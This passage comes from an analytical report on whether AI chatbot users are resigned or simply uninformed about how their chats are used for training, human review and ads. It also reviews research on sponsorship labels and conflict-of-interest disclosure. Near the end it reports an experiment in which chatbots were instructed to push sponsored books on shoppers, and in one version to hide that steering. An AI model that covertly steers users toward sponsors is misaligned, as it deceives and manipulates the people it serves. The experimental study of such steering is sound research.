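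Employers, like technology companies, can cultivate resignation. Bagger (2021) came to this conclusion in *An organisational cultivation of digital resignation* after interviewing 21 Danish office workers whose employers used Workplace, a version of Facebook for organisations. A worker can hardly refuse software that her colleagues use for everyday communication, and her employer may have introduced it without thinking about her privacy.

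### When giving up makes sense

Resignation could be rational, as Draper and Turow take it to be, if a refusal takes time worth more than the harm it removes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 50 services use a woman's data, that together they do her $100 of harm a year, and that each refusal takes $5 worth of her time. If each service causes an equal share of the harm, her options are as follows.

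| What she does | Cost | Harm removed | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses one service | $5 | $2 | Loses $3 |
| Refuses all 50 separately | $250 | $100 | Loses $150 |
| Makes one refusal that covers all 50 | $5 | $100 | Gains $95 |

The user has good reason to ignore each separate prompt, even though she minds the total harm and would pay $5 to end it. If a single refusal could cover all 50 services, as some browser signals are designed to do, she should use it even if she gave it only a 10% chance of working, because the expected benefit would be $10.

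In this example, each refusal works perfectly but removes too little harm to be worth the trouble, so she can give up without believing that refusing will fail. The chef's remark about his voice messages is similar. He said that one message made no difference beside everything else the AI had, not that it would record him anyway when he typed.

The even split is the least realistic part of the calculation, and changing it can make refusal look better or worse. Companies may learn the same fact from many sources. If any one of the 50 services could do the full $100 of harm by itself, refusing 49 of them would cost $245 and prevent none of the harm. The farmer in the Chinese study reasoned roughly this way when he said that avoiding one app was pointless because his data would leak through others.

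But most of the harm may also come from a single service. If one service accounts for $60 of the $100, refusing it gains her $55, while the other 49 cause only about 82 cents of harm each, so she should refuse that one and not bother refusing the rest. The man who withheld only particularly important things did something similar. A person who stops refusing altogether because most refusals are pointless will miss the few that are worthwhile.

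Finding the few prompts that matter takes effort, which the $5 figure may not include. A user would have to learn what each service does with her data before she knew which prompts those were. One participant in the Chinese study, a factory worker, said he could say a little less to his phone but had no idea how much it had recorded. When people can't tell which choices are important, ignoring all of them is easier to defend.

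### Do people underrate what they can do?

The calculation shows that giving up can be rational, but people may still do it for bad reasons. If cynicism is a coping mechanism, as Hoffmann and colleagues propose, a person who wants to keep using an app has a motive to believe that protecting herself is futile. She might then keep believing this even when a useful setting appears.

The Chinese interviews give some support to both views. Most people tried to protect themselves before they gave up, so they didn't adopt the belief merely to excuse their inaction. But they often had little evidence for it. One driver stopped splitting his questions to an AI across separate windows because he felt that it knew everything anyway, though he admitted that he had "no clear evidence". People rarely get clear evidence, because when a refusal works, the company doesn't use the data and the user sees nothing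 happen.

The main objection is that users underrate what single actions achieve. Some may also underrate their own abilities. *Privy* (2026) tests software that interprets a service's privacy policy and guides users through exercising their rights. People who struggled with these tasks alone often completed them with the software's help and became more confident. Some of them might previously have mistaken a difficult task for an impossible one.

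One reply is that the software changed the task as well as the users. It did much of the work of finding and interpreting the right instructions, which made refusing easier. Someone who had earlier decided that refusing took too much effort may have been right. The researchers partly accept this, describing resignation as "infrastructural" as well as a matter of attitude, because people disengage when a system demands too much of them. Completing a task also shows only that a person found the setting or sent the request. It doesn't show how much harm they avoided, especially if dozens of other companies hold similar data.

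This reply works well against the claim that resigned people are simply mistaken, but less well for a setting that takes one click and covers something the user cares about a great deal, such as whether a company trains on her medical questions. The harm there may be concentrated, so a general belief that nothing helps could lead her to a bad decision. Whether giving up is rational therefore depends on the particular choice, especially on how much time refusing takes. If each refusal in the example took 25 cents' worth of time instead of $5, refusing all 50 services would take $12.50 worth of time and remove $100 of harm. The same woman, with the same worries, would then have good reason to refuse them all.

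## Are users of AI assistants resigned or uninformed?

The company behind an AI assistant may train models on a chat, keep facts from it in the assistant's memory for later conversations, let staff or contractors read it, or use it to choose ads. Users can refuse some of these uses with a few clicks, but they can't refuse others. A user who doesn't object may not know about these uses, or may know and see no point in objecting.

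### What the companies ask users to accept

All the large providers train on chats by default. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the policies, help pages and screens of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026, and found that all five train on consumers' chats unless the user objects. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford, whose 2025 study Christakis cites, found the same at six American developers, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The two studies cover eight companies in total, so a user who dislikes the default can't avoid it by switching to another big assistant. Both studies rely on what companies publish, and neither shows what happens to the data afterwards.

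Anthropic describes this differently in *Is my data used for model training?*, where it says it trains on chats if "you choose to allow us" to. Both descriptions are fair, since the 2025 consent window made users choose but had the training toggle on by default.

The table below lists the main choices as of late 2026. It draws mostly on the companies' own pages: OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and *Ads in ChatGPT*, the Anthropic page, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and a Meta announcement (2025).

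| Use of chats | Default | Where to refuse | What refusing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: training | On | Settings, "Data controls" | Nothing that OpenAI mentions |
| ChatGPT: personalised ads (US) | On | Settings, "Ad controls" | Nothing, but other ads remain |
| ChatGPT: any ads, Free plan | On where ads run | Settings, "Ad controls" | Fewer messages, some tools |
| Claude: training | On in the 2025 window | Privacy settings | Nothing that Anthropic mentions |
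| Gemini: training | On for adults | "Keep activity" setting | Google keeps new chats for only 72 hours |
| Meta AI: ads and recommendations | On in most regions | No setting | Giving up Meta AI |

While Gemini's "Keep activity" setting is on, Google saves a user's chats, by default for 18 months, and may train on them. Turning it off stops the training on future chats, but the user also loses her longer history. Christakis criticises this kind of trade-off and recommends that companies let people keep their full history with training disabled. Google treats recordings more cautiously than text. It says it uses audio, and video from Gemini's live mode, to improve its services only if the user turns this on.

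Opting out of training doesn't exclude every conversation. OpenAI applies the choice only to new conversations, and it may still train on a whole conversation if the user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Anthropic stores a conversation for up to five years after such a click and may train on it. Google collects the last 24 hours of chats along with the feedback. A user who has opted out and then marks down a bad answer about her health could let the company train on the conversation she wanted to protect. Anthropic may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its safety team, even if the user has opted out.

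All three companies offer temporary chats, which they don't use for training. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and Google keeps one for 72 hours. A person who cares mainly about a few sensitive conversations could use temporary chats for those and ignore the other settings, provided she knows the mode exists and remembers to turn it on before she starts typing.

Users have less say over who reads their chats. OpenAI says authorised staff and contractors may view them for four reasons: to investigate abuse or security incidents, to provide support and fix problems, to handle legal matters, and to improve models. Opting out of training rules out only the last of these. Turning off Gemini's setting stops people from reading chats to improve the service, but not from reading them to keep it safe. Once a reviewer has seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years,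 even if the user deletes it. Google does disconnect chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers.

Christakis found that all five providers reserve the right to have people read conversations, and that only Gemini warned users about this in the app. OpenAI advises people not to enter sensitive information that they would not want someone to review, but this advice is on a help page that few people will open during a chat.

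When ChatGPT's memory and ad personalisation are both on, OpenAI may use saved memories and recent chats to pick ads. The memory settings are under "Personalization", apart from both the training and the advertising controls. Someone who lets ChatGPT remember that she has a dog, to get suitable holiday suggestions, may not realise that this could also lead to ads for dog food.

Meta AI offers the least control over advertising, because users can't opt out. However, Meta does not use their WhatsApp conversations with the assistant to personalise their other accounts unless they have linked the accounts in its Accounts Center. According to Proton, a company that sells privacy services, the change did not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea.

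The campaign group EPIC complains that Meta's email to users about the change contained only a brief update: "We'll start using your interactions with AIs to personalize your experiences and ads." Some people who kept using the assistant may have missed that sentence.

### How advertising in ChatGPT works

OpenAI began showing ads to American adults on ChatGPT's Free and low-cost Go plans on February 9, 2026. It added eight countries over the next six months and announced 31 more in August (*ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026). By October 21 the total was 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. Over 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, though those on more expensive plans, such as Plus and Pro, see no ads.

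Outside Europe, a user can stop OpenAI from using past chats and memory to choose ads, or switch off personalisation entirely. OpenAI then matches ads to the current conversation.

Users have to give up more to remove ads altogether. A user on the Free plan opens the ad controls, selects "Change plan to go ad-free", chooses "Reduce message limits" and confirms. The label "Reduce message limits" tells her what she gives up but doesn't mention that the ads will go away. She gets fewer messages a day and may lose tools such as image generation. When she reaches a limit, ChatGPT may show her a banner with a button that brings the ads back. Go subscribers can't use this option, although they pay. To remove ads, they have to drop to the Free plan or buy a more expensive one.

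A user who keeps the ads under these terms isn't necessarily resigned. She can see that refusing works, because the ads disappear, but she may prefer to have image generation. Switching off training has no visible effect, so users can far more easily believe that refusing is pointless.

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) describes three modes. If a user consents, OpenAI may personalise ads using her past chats, her responses to earlier ads and information from advertisers. If she doesn't consent, she sees generic ads, which OpenAI selects using the current chat, her location, the time of day and her type of device. For generic ads, OpenAI relies on its "legitimate interests", a ground in European data law that does not require consent. She can also choose a free mode without ads but with "additional limits".

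Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, points out that this is OpenAI's own account of the law, not a regulator's decision or a court ruling. Whether people can validly consent under such terms is a separate question. Cornelißen also corrects press reports that OpenAI does not use chat histories to select ads. It does not use them for generic ads, but it does use them if the user consents. A European who followed the news could easily believe that it never does.

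The personalised mode was not used at first. PPC Land, a publication about online advertising, quotes the email that OpenAI sent to European users: "To begin, ads will not be personalised". An American on the Free plan who never opened the settings allowed OpenAI to use her past chats for advertising if memory was on, while a German who also left the settings alone did not. The two could have had the same attitude to privacy, but the German kept more of it because OpenAI had set a different default.

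Even people who follow the subject can easily miss that OpenAI receives data from advertisers, which can include what a person has bought from them. OpenAI often repeats that advertisers never see users' chats. That promise doesn't cover purchases, and a user who remembers only the promise may assume that OpenAI and advertisers exchange no personal data at all.

### What chatbot users write about privacy

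Some chatbot users are resigned. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh, 2025) analyzes about 2.5 million posts from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with over seven million members. The posts date from December 2022, when the forum opened, to July 2024.

Most posts on the forum aren't about privacy, so the researchers first had to find the ones that were. They drew up 118 keywords and picked 600 posts that contained at least one and 600 that contained none. Two researchers labelled all 1,200 by hand, and the team used the labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. The classifier identified 30,240 posts as being about security or privacy, about 1.2% of the total. The researchers then closely read samples of these posts until they found no new themes, which happened after 440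 posts.

They found four broad attitudes among the people who wrote these posts. Cautious users adjusted their settings and limited what they typed. Inquisitive users wanted to know how companies collect, use and store their data. Dismissive users played down the risks or thought the benefits outweighed them. Resigned users saw data sharing as an unavoidable part of digital life.

These findings do not show how common each attitude is, because the four attitudes come from the close reading, which was designed to capture the range of views. Ali and colleagues used a language model to count particular concerns across all 30,240 posts, and found that 43.7% were about what data companies collect and 11.1% about transparency and control. The 1.2% figure doesn't establish indifference, since people visit the forum to discuss everything ChatGPT does.

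Forum posts are also a poor way to find uninformed users, because people who have never heard that companies train on chats will not post about it. Inquisitive users come closest to being uninformed, but they already know enough to ask. People who post about chatbots on Reddit are probably also better informed than the average user.

The posts do show both doubt and misunderstanding. One user thought there was "no way to know they will actually delete your data". That is largely correct, because a user can't inspect a company's servers. OpenAI promises to delete cleared chats within 30 days, unless it keeps them for security or legal reasons or has already separated them from the user's account. Another user wrote that ChatGPT's privacy policy "literally says they will sell" personal data. Christakis found that all five companies promise not to sell it, so this user had probably misread the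 policy, although the post predates the documents Christakis examined.

Companies can add to users' confusion even when they offer a working control. One person complained that OpenAI had renamed its training setting, so that published guides no longer matched what people saw on the screen. The old name included the words "model training", and the new one was about improving the model "for everyone". A user who could not find the old name might wrongly conclude that the option had been removed, and become resigned as a result.

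The Reddit posts end before OpenAI introduced advertising and Anthropic began training on consumer chats, so attitudes may have changed. Smaller, more recent studies suggest that similar problems persist. One user of a romantic companion app complained in 2026 that there was no way to delete all chats with a bot, and had evidently looked for one. Such frustration could lead to resignation, as it did for many of the smartphone users in the Chinese interviews.

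In a 2026 study, no participant looked for the chatbot's privacy controls until the researchers displayed them. This result is harder to interpret, because participants may not have known the controls existed or may have been too resigned to look for them. But if resignation had been the main obstacle, displaying the controls should not have made much difference.

### What users do not know

Ignorance is easier to measure than resignation. In June 2026, 53% of the American adults in DuckDuckGo's *Survey* did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. Only 25% knew that courts or law enforcement can subpoena chats. When the company asked about that and five other facts, such as whether employees can review conversations, 43% knew none of the six.

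DuckDuckGo has a commercial interest in these results. It runs Duck.ai, a chat service that it markets as private and recommends on the same page, so it benefits if people are alarmed to learn that its rivals train on their chats. It does publish its sample size, dates and recruitment method, and the finding on training is plausible, but an independent replication would be welcome.

The 53% also doesn't describe chatbot users alone, because the 1,944 respondents, drawn from an online panel, included people who don't use AI and have less reason to know how it works. Users seem to know somewhat more. About a third of self-described active AI users were unaware of any of the six facts, compared with 43% of the whole sample. DuckDuckGo set quotas for age, gender and region but did not weight the results, so the sample may not match the population in other respects, such as education.

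The survey could also understate ignorance because DuckDuckGo appears to have described each fact and asked whether people knew it. Some respondents will say yes to avoid looking foolish, or because the statement sounds familiar. A true-or-false test like the one in the Annenberg surveys catches more of these people because some of its statements are false. Christakis cites a study by Julia Ive and colleagues in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks of chatbots. That is higher than DuckDuckGo's figure, but it covers more than knowledge of training.

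In the same survey, 58% said they were uncomfortable with companies using their conversations for training. The published figures don't show how many of these people had been unaware of the practice, so it isn't clear whether they would refuse if they were better informed.

If 53% were unaware or unsure, 47% already knew. The 47% who knew can't account for all 58% who objected, so at least 11% of the sample must have been both uninformed and uncomfortable. The share who both knew and objected could be anywhere from 5% (58% minus 53%) to 47%. Only people in that group could have been resigned about training in particular before the survey told them about it. Resignation about training could therefore be a minor problem, or it could affect nearly half of American adults.

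Even the people who knew and objected may not be resigned. Some will have switched training off, and others may find the assistant useful enough to put up with it. DuckDuckGo also found that 39% had no trust in large AI companies to protect their data, while 14% mostly or completely trusted them. Low trust makes it easier to believe that a setting will not work, but a person can distrust OpenAI and still expect it to honour an opt-out, if only because ignoring one could get it into trouble.

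Among AI users in the survey, 32% said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from people such as a close friend, a parent or a doctor. This fits ignorance a little better than resignation, because a person who expects a company to read and reuse her secrets has a reason to keep them to herself. In the Chinese survey of social media users, those with more privacy fatigue intended to disclose less. But some people may fully understand the terms and still confide in a chatbot, because they care more about what their doctor or mother thinks than about what a company stores.

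### Which explanation has more support?

At present, there is better evidence that users are uninformed than that they are resigned. Surveys have measured how many people are uninformed, and even allowing for DuckDuckGo's interest in the result and the non-users in its sample, it seems likely that a large minority of chatbot users don't know that companies train on their conversations by default. This is plausible given how complicated the terms are. Users have to keep track of separate settings for training, memory and advertising, and also learn that giving a thumbs-down can override one of them.

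The Reddit study shows that some chatbot users feel resigned, but nobody has measured how common this is. The Annenberg figure of 74% comes from a 2022 survey about companies' use of data in general. People who feel powerless over their data everywhere else probably feel the same way when they use ChatGPT, but their attitude to assistants could differ, for example because they regard a chat as more private than a web search.

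Users can also be both resigned and uninformed. In the 2022 survey, 57% of Americans were resigned and failed the knowledge test. Something similar could easily be true of assistant users, because a person may understand one step and be mistaken about the next. A user may know that OpenAI trains on chats, dislike it, and assume she can't stop it because she has never heard of the setting. She is resigned by definition, but telling her where to find the setting might change what she does. It wouldn't help a user who already knows where the setting is but doubts that it does anything.

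To tell resigned users from uninformed ones, researchers would have to ask the same people whether they know about a particular use of their chats, object to it, know how to refuse, and expect refusal to work. DuckDuckGo's published results cover whether people know about and object to the use of chats for training, but not how many people gave each combination of answers. Researchers would also need to see people's actual settings, since self-reports of privacy behaviour are unreliable.

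The companies already hold much of this information. In its early advertising results, OpenAI reported how rarely people dismissed ads, but not how many had turned off personalisation or gone ad-free. A company could also run a simple test on users who have said they object to training. It would tell one group only that training is on, show a second group the switch as well, and show a third group both the switch and an independent auditor's confirmation that it works. If many people in the first group found the setting, they had not acted earlier because they were uninformed. Comparing the second and third groups would separate the effect of the switch from that of the audit.

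## Does recognising persuasion help people resist it?

People who recognise an attempt to persuade them usually become a little more sceptical, but there is much less evidence that they choose differently. In some experiments, clients who learned that their adviser would profit from bad advice trusted the advice less but followed it more often. This matters for AI assistants because a "sponsored" label protects users only if they act on the information.

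### The persuasion knowledge model

Most research on this question builds on *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994), which describes how people learn to recognise and deal with attempts to influence them. In the model, people draw on their knowledge of the topic, the persuader and persuasion itself. If an assistant recommends a mattress, for example, the user may know something about mattresses, about the company behind the assistant and how it earns money, and about sales tactics, such as mentioning that a sale ends tonight in order to hurry people.

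A mattress expert could judge the recommendation on its merits without thinking about who paid for it. But many people ask an assistant because they aren't experts, so they have to rely more on what they know about the company and its tactics.

Recognising a persuasion tactic changes how people interpret it. If an AI assistant says that many people with back pain like a particular mattress, the user may take this as helpful information. Once she learns that the manufacturer paid for the recommendation, she sees the same words as a sales pitch and may feel deceived.

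Friestad and Wright write about coping with persuasion, which need not mean resisting it, because users have their own goals. A user who needs a mattress this week may recognise the pitch, check that the price is reasonable and buy the mattress anyway. If it suits her, she has coped well. A label can therefore work without changing what people buy, and a label that put everyone off a product would hurt the people it suited.

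Recognising an advertisement is also different from distrusting it. A reader may recognise an ad for a brand she has used for years and still believe it, or distrust an honest review because she wrongly suspects that somebody paid for it.

### What sponsorship labels did before AI assistants

Labels on sponsored content help people recognise advertising but have no clear effect on whether they intend to buy. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 57 data sets on labels for material such as product placements in films and sponsored blog posts. Each study compared people who saw a label with people who did not. The table shows the average correlation between seeing a label and each outcome.

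| Outcome | Correlation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | 0.255 | Yes |
| Understanding that it aims to persuade | 0.257 | Yes |
| Resistance, such as scepticism or feeling deceived | 0.110 | Yes |
| Finding the message or its source credible | −0.132 | Yes |
| Liking the brand | −0.108 | Yes |
| Intending to buy or otherwise favour the brand | −0.023 | No |

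As a rough guide, if half the participants saw a label and half of all participants recognised the ad, a correlation of 0.255 would mean that about 63% recognised it with a label and 37% without. The same calculation for intentions would give 49% with a label and 51% without. People's actual purchases may differ from their intentions.

The averages combine labels with very different effects. Labels that used the word "advertising" had about twice as large an effect on recognition as labels that did not (0.418 against 0.204). Labels that stated the intent to persuade helped people understand that intent more than labels that did not (0.449 against 0.203), though few studies tested labels that stated it. The correlation between labels and recognition was 0.300 for adults but only 0.019 for children and adolescents, so labels hardly helped young people.

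Boerman and Van Reijmersdal (2016) reviewed 21 studies in *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising* and concluded that awareness of advertising disclosures is rather low, although people who do notice them tend to use what they know about persuasion. Disclosures may be even harder to notice with AI, since Liao, Sun and Evans (2026) found in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that people were less likely to recognise ads inside AI-written search summaries, even when the ads were labelled.

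Recognition and understanding also seem to have different effects. Eisend and colleagues found that people who recognised content as advertising remembered the brand better but liked it no less, while people who understood that the content was meant to persuade them liked the brand less. A small "sponsored" label could therefore make a brand more memorable without making people more careful. This part of the evidence is weaker, because researchers can decide who sees a label but not who understands it. Sceptical people may both spot the intent more often and like brands less to begin with.

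### When advisers admit a conflict of interest

These results are hard to judge because, under the model's idea of coping, buying an advertised product may be a good decision. Experiments on conflicts of interest avoid this problem because the researchers know which choice is better for the participant. They also resemble a different risk from AI assistants. An ad beside an answer is separate from the advice, but a company with a financial stake in the answer itself is more like a doctor who receives research funding from a drug manufacturer.

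In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), 147 students played a guessing game. Estimators saw a jar of coins for ten seconds from about three feet away and earned more the closer their guess was to its value. Advisers examined the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggestion for an estimator. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was too high. In one group, estimators learned from a bold note under the suggestion that the adviser's pay depended on a high estimate.

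Cain's dissertation gives the results. The six jars held $18.16 on average.

| What increased the adviser's pay | Average advice | Average estimate | Average error | Estimator's earnings per jar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates (disclosed) | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| High estimates (not disclosed) | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| High estimates (disclosed) | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

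Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4. Estimators seem to have trusted these suggestions less, since the gap between advice and estimate grew by about $2.50, but this did not offset the extra exaggeration. Their errors were significantly larger with disclosure, while the fall in their earnings was not quite statistically significant.

One flaw in using coin jars was that students tended to underestimate how much they held, so inflated advice sometimes moved people closer to the truth. The average estimate with disclosure was almost exactly right, and estimators did worse only because their individual guesses were further off in both directions.

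Cain and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment with 261 people. Participants estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, and each estimator kept the same adviser throughout. Advisers whose pay rose with the estimate suggested about $236,000 on average when they did not disclose this and $255,000 when they did. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. This time, estimators discounted the advice significantly more when they knew about the conflict of interest, and discounting made their estimates more accurate. They still earned over a third less per house with disclosure ($0.87) than without it ($1.37).

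Disclosure probably made the advisers exaggerate for two reasons. An adviser who expects the client to discount his advice may inflate it to compensate. He may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later experiments on both mechanisms.

Clients may be unable to correct for bias even when they want to. Cain's dissertation describes another experiment in which 112 students answered factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted their answer to be artificially high, or artificially low. The suggestions pulled the students' answers up or down, and the warnings made no significant difference. The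 students had a reason to resist, because accurate answers improved their chance of a $100 prize. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the warnings, but it suggests that people can know about an influence and still be unable to remove it.

### Pressure to follow distrusted advice

Disclosure can also put pressure on the client. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013), the first of six experiments paired 240 members of the public as advisers and choosers. The chooser picked one of two dice rolls, each with its own small prizes. Roll A was better, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. But in most pairs, the adviser could win a prize only if the chooser took roll B.

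The share of choosers who took B rose from 42% when these advisers kept quiet about their interest to 76% when they had to disclose it. Choosers could read both lists of prizes, so they did not need the adviser to tell them which roll was better. More frequent recommendations of B don't explain the increase either, because even among choosers whose adviser recommended B, the share who took it rose from 53% to 81%.

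Choosers who learned of the adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. Sah and colleagues call this the "panhandler effect". When both people know that the adviser gains if the chooser picks B, the disclosure sounds like a request for a favour, which is awkward to refuse in person.

The effect persisted when the stakes were higher. In the second experiment, the top prize was a $50 voucher and the gap between the rolls was wider, and disclosure raised the share taking B from 30% to 75%. The source of the disclosure also mattered. In the fourth experiment, 77% took B when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, compared with 60% when the researchers disclosed it and 43% when the researchers disclosed it without the adviser's knowledge.

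The researchers also let some choosers decide after the adviser had left. Among these choosers, 42% took B with disclosure, compared with 12% without it. Privacy reduced the pressure, but some of it remained, perhaps because choosers knew the adviser would still lose a $5 voucher if they picked A.

These two kinds of backfire probably apply to AI assistants to different degrees. Few users are likely to worry about disappointing a chatbot or the company behind it, so the pressure to comply should be weaker than it is face to face. Moral licensing might still affect the people at the company who decide how far sponsors may influence answers. They might feel freer to allow more influence if every answer carries a warning, though these experiments did not test such decisions.

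### Contrary results

*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) summarises three studies by other researchers in which disclosure reduced bias. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009), disclosure reduced bias when clients could punish advisers. Koch and Schmidt found a similar benefit when clients received feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Sah later found that disclosure reduced bias in medical settings, where putting the patient first is a strong norm.

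Cain and Banker object that many advisers in these studies knew they were giving wrong answers, so disclosure exposed plain lies. In Church and Kuang's experiment, a client who chose to punish a lying adviser always succeeded, even if she had not detected the lie. Real advisers, however, often believe their own biased advice, and a bad outcome could just be bad luck.

Cain helped run the experiments that the other studies challenge, so he has a stake in this argument, but it seems largely right. It also limits what his own results show, because if disclosure works when clients can identify bad advice and do something about it, its effect depends on the setting. Cain accepts this in his dissertation and suggests that disclosure could help experienced clients such as institutional investors, who know how much to discount the advice.

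For *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment, in which advisers had reasons to worry about their reputations. They concluded that even then, mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

Disclosure may also harm good advisers. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, note that earlier researchers often studied disclosure only alongside poor advice. Their six experiments, with 1,766 participants, covered advisers who gave good advice but had to disclose a conflict of interest, and they describe a "disclosure penalty" for these advisers. A client who discounts good advice because of a disclosure ends up worse off, even though she has successfully resisted persuasion.

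Users of AI assistants look more like ordinary house buyers than institutional investors. Someone who buys the recommended mattress never learns how well she would have slept on the others, so she gets little feedback about the advice. She might do better with a second opinion from someone with nothing to gain. Robertson (2011) found that access to an unbiased adviser affected laypeople's performance more than anything else, but that they were poor judges of when they needed one.

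### Does resignation about data carry over to persuasion?

A person who has given up on controlling her data might also give up resisting persuasion. She could recognise that an assistant is steering her toward a sponsor and follow its advice anyway, because she assumes every other source has a sponsor too. Better labels would not help her much, since she already believes the advice is sponsored.

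There is some evidence that people feel resigned to manipulation. *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it* (Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues, 2021) describes a study by Maier and Harr in which Swedish students thought online manipulation was impossible to avoid. But the students also thought that benefits such as free services outweighed the harm, so some may simply have found the trade fair.

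A trend in the meta-analysis of sponsorship labels is also consistent with resignation. Over the years, labels continued to activate people's persuasion knowledge but did less damage to their opinion of the brand. People may have come to accept advertising they used to resent, or sponsored content may have become more useful or less deceptive.

The main reason for doubt is that ignoring a recommendation is easy and works immediately. Unlike someone who opts out of data collection, a person who ignores a mattress ad and buys a different mattress knows she has succeeded. In the terms used earlier in this report, *p* is close to 1 and *c* is close to zero, so even a small objection gives her reason to refuse.

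Fatigue may also weaken users' privacy but protect them from advertising, because a user who is too tired to deal with privacy settings usually leaves data collection on, while one who is too tired to deal with advertising buys nothing. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues cite research by Shaw which found that travel websites had warned of scarce rooms so often that consumers ignored such warnings, even on other kinds of websites.

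Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues' survey comes closest to measuring both attitudes. In July 2020 they asked 406 British adults how worried they were about manipulative websites and apps, and showed them nine examples of manipulative design. Some pushed people to share data, and others to spend money or time. Most respondents (59%) identified at least five of the nine.

Recognising a design did not always go with feeling able to resist it. On a hotel booking page, 84% of respondents spotted the messages about high demand and limited time, but on average respondents still thought such messages would probably influence them (0.39 on a scale from −2 to 2). Fewer (71%) spotted a button worded to shame them, "No thanks, I like wearing lame clothes", but respondents rated its influence much lower on average (−0.85). Respondents were predicting their own behaviour after reading an explanation of each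 trick, so they could behave differently on a real website.

Overall, the respondents sounded more overconfident than resigned. They worried about the effect of manipulative design on other people (0.60 on the same scale) but tended not to worry about its effect on themselves (−0.29). One said, "I know myself well enough to question things and not get manipulated." The survey had no questions about whether people wanted control over their data or felt they had it, so it can't show whether those who are resigned about data are also resigned about persuasion.

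Ignoring an assistant's recommendation may sometimes create extra work. Someone who scrolls past a mattress ad loses nothing, but if she asked the assistant which mattress to buy and distrusts the answer, she has to do the research she wanted to avoid. If she suspects that any answer could be biased, she has to check all of them, and at some point the assistant is no longer worth using. She also can't ignore steering that works by leaving out a good product.

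People who are resigned about their data can therefore probably still ignore an ad beside an answer. They could more easily become resigned to steering within the answer, where they have no simple way to tell whether their efforts to resist have worked.

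## Do labels and warnings weaken steering by an AI assistant?

Labels have done little so far to weaken steering by an AI assistant. In experiments, people followed a persuasive chatbot almost as often with a "Sponsored" label as without one, and a label saying that AI wrote a text made no measurable difference. Warnings that explain how a chatbot may try to persuade its users have worked better, at least on political topics. Most of these experiments test steering inside the chatbot's answer, but ChatGPT, the most popular assistant, shows its ads outside the answer. The results are therefore better evidence of what assistants could do than of what ChatGPT does now.

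### An experiment with sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran an experiment that closely resembled ordinary shopping. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers, who expected to receive the book they chose, to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others.

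Each participant used one of five versions of the shop. The chatbots ran on five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The results did not differ significantly between models.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in keeping the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
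| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | −5.2 points |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | −5.2 points |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference to the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but telling the chatbot to persuade them more than doubled it.

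In one version of the study, the researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products and labeled every sponsored book "Sponsored". The share of participants who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower than without the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The labels may still have had an effect. The standard error, which measures how much a percentage would vary by chance if the researchers repeated the experiment, was 2.4 points without labels and 2.5 with them. The standard error of the difference is therefore √(2.4² + 2.5²), or about 3.5 points. A 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side of the measured difference, from roughly −12 to +1 points. The labels may have prevented as many as 12 sponsored choices per 100 shoppers or caused one more.

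Salvi and colleagues give a wider interval, from −15.2 to 3.8, because they adjusted for making ten comparisons. They also chose group sizes to detect effects of about 10 points, so they could easily have missed a real effect of five or six. The version with labels ran about two weeks after the version without them, and small differences between the two groups of recruits could have affected the comparison too.

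The instructions to persuade raised the rate about 34 points above the neutral chatbot's, so even a 12-point reduction from labels would undo only about a third of the steering. The best estimate, a 5.7-point reduction, would undo about a sixth.

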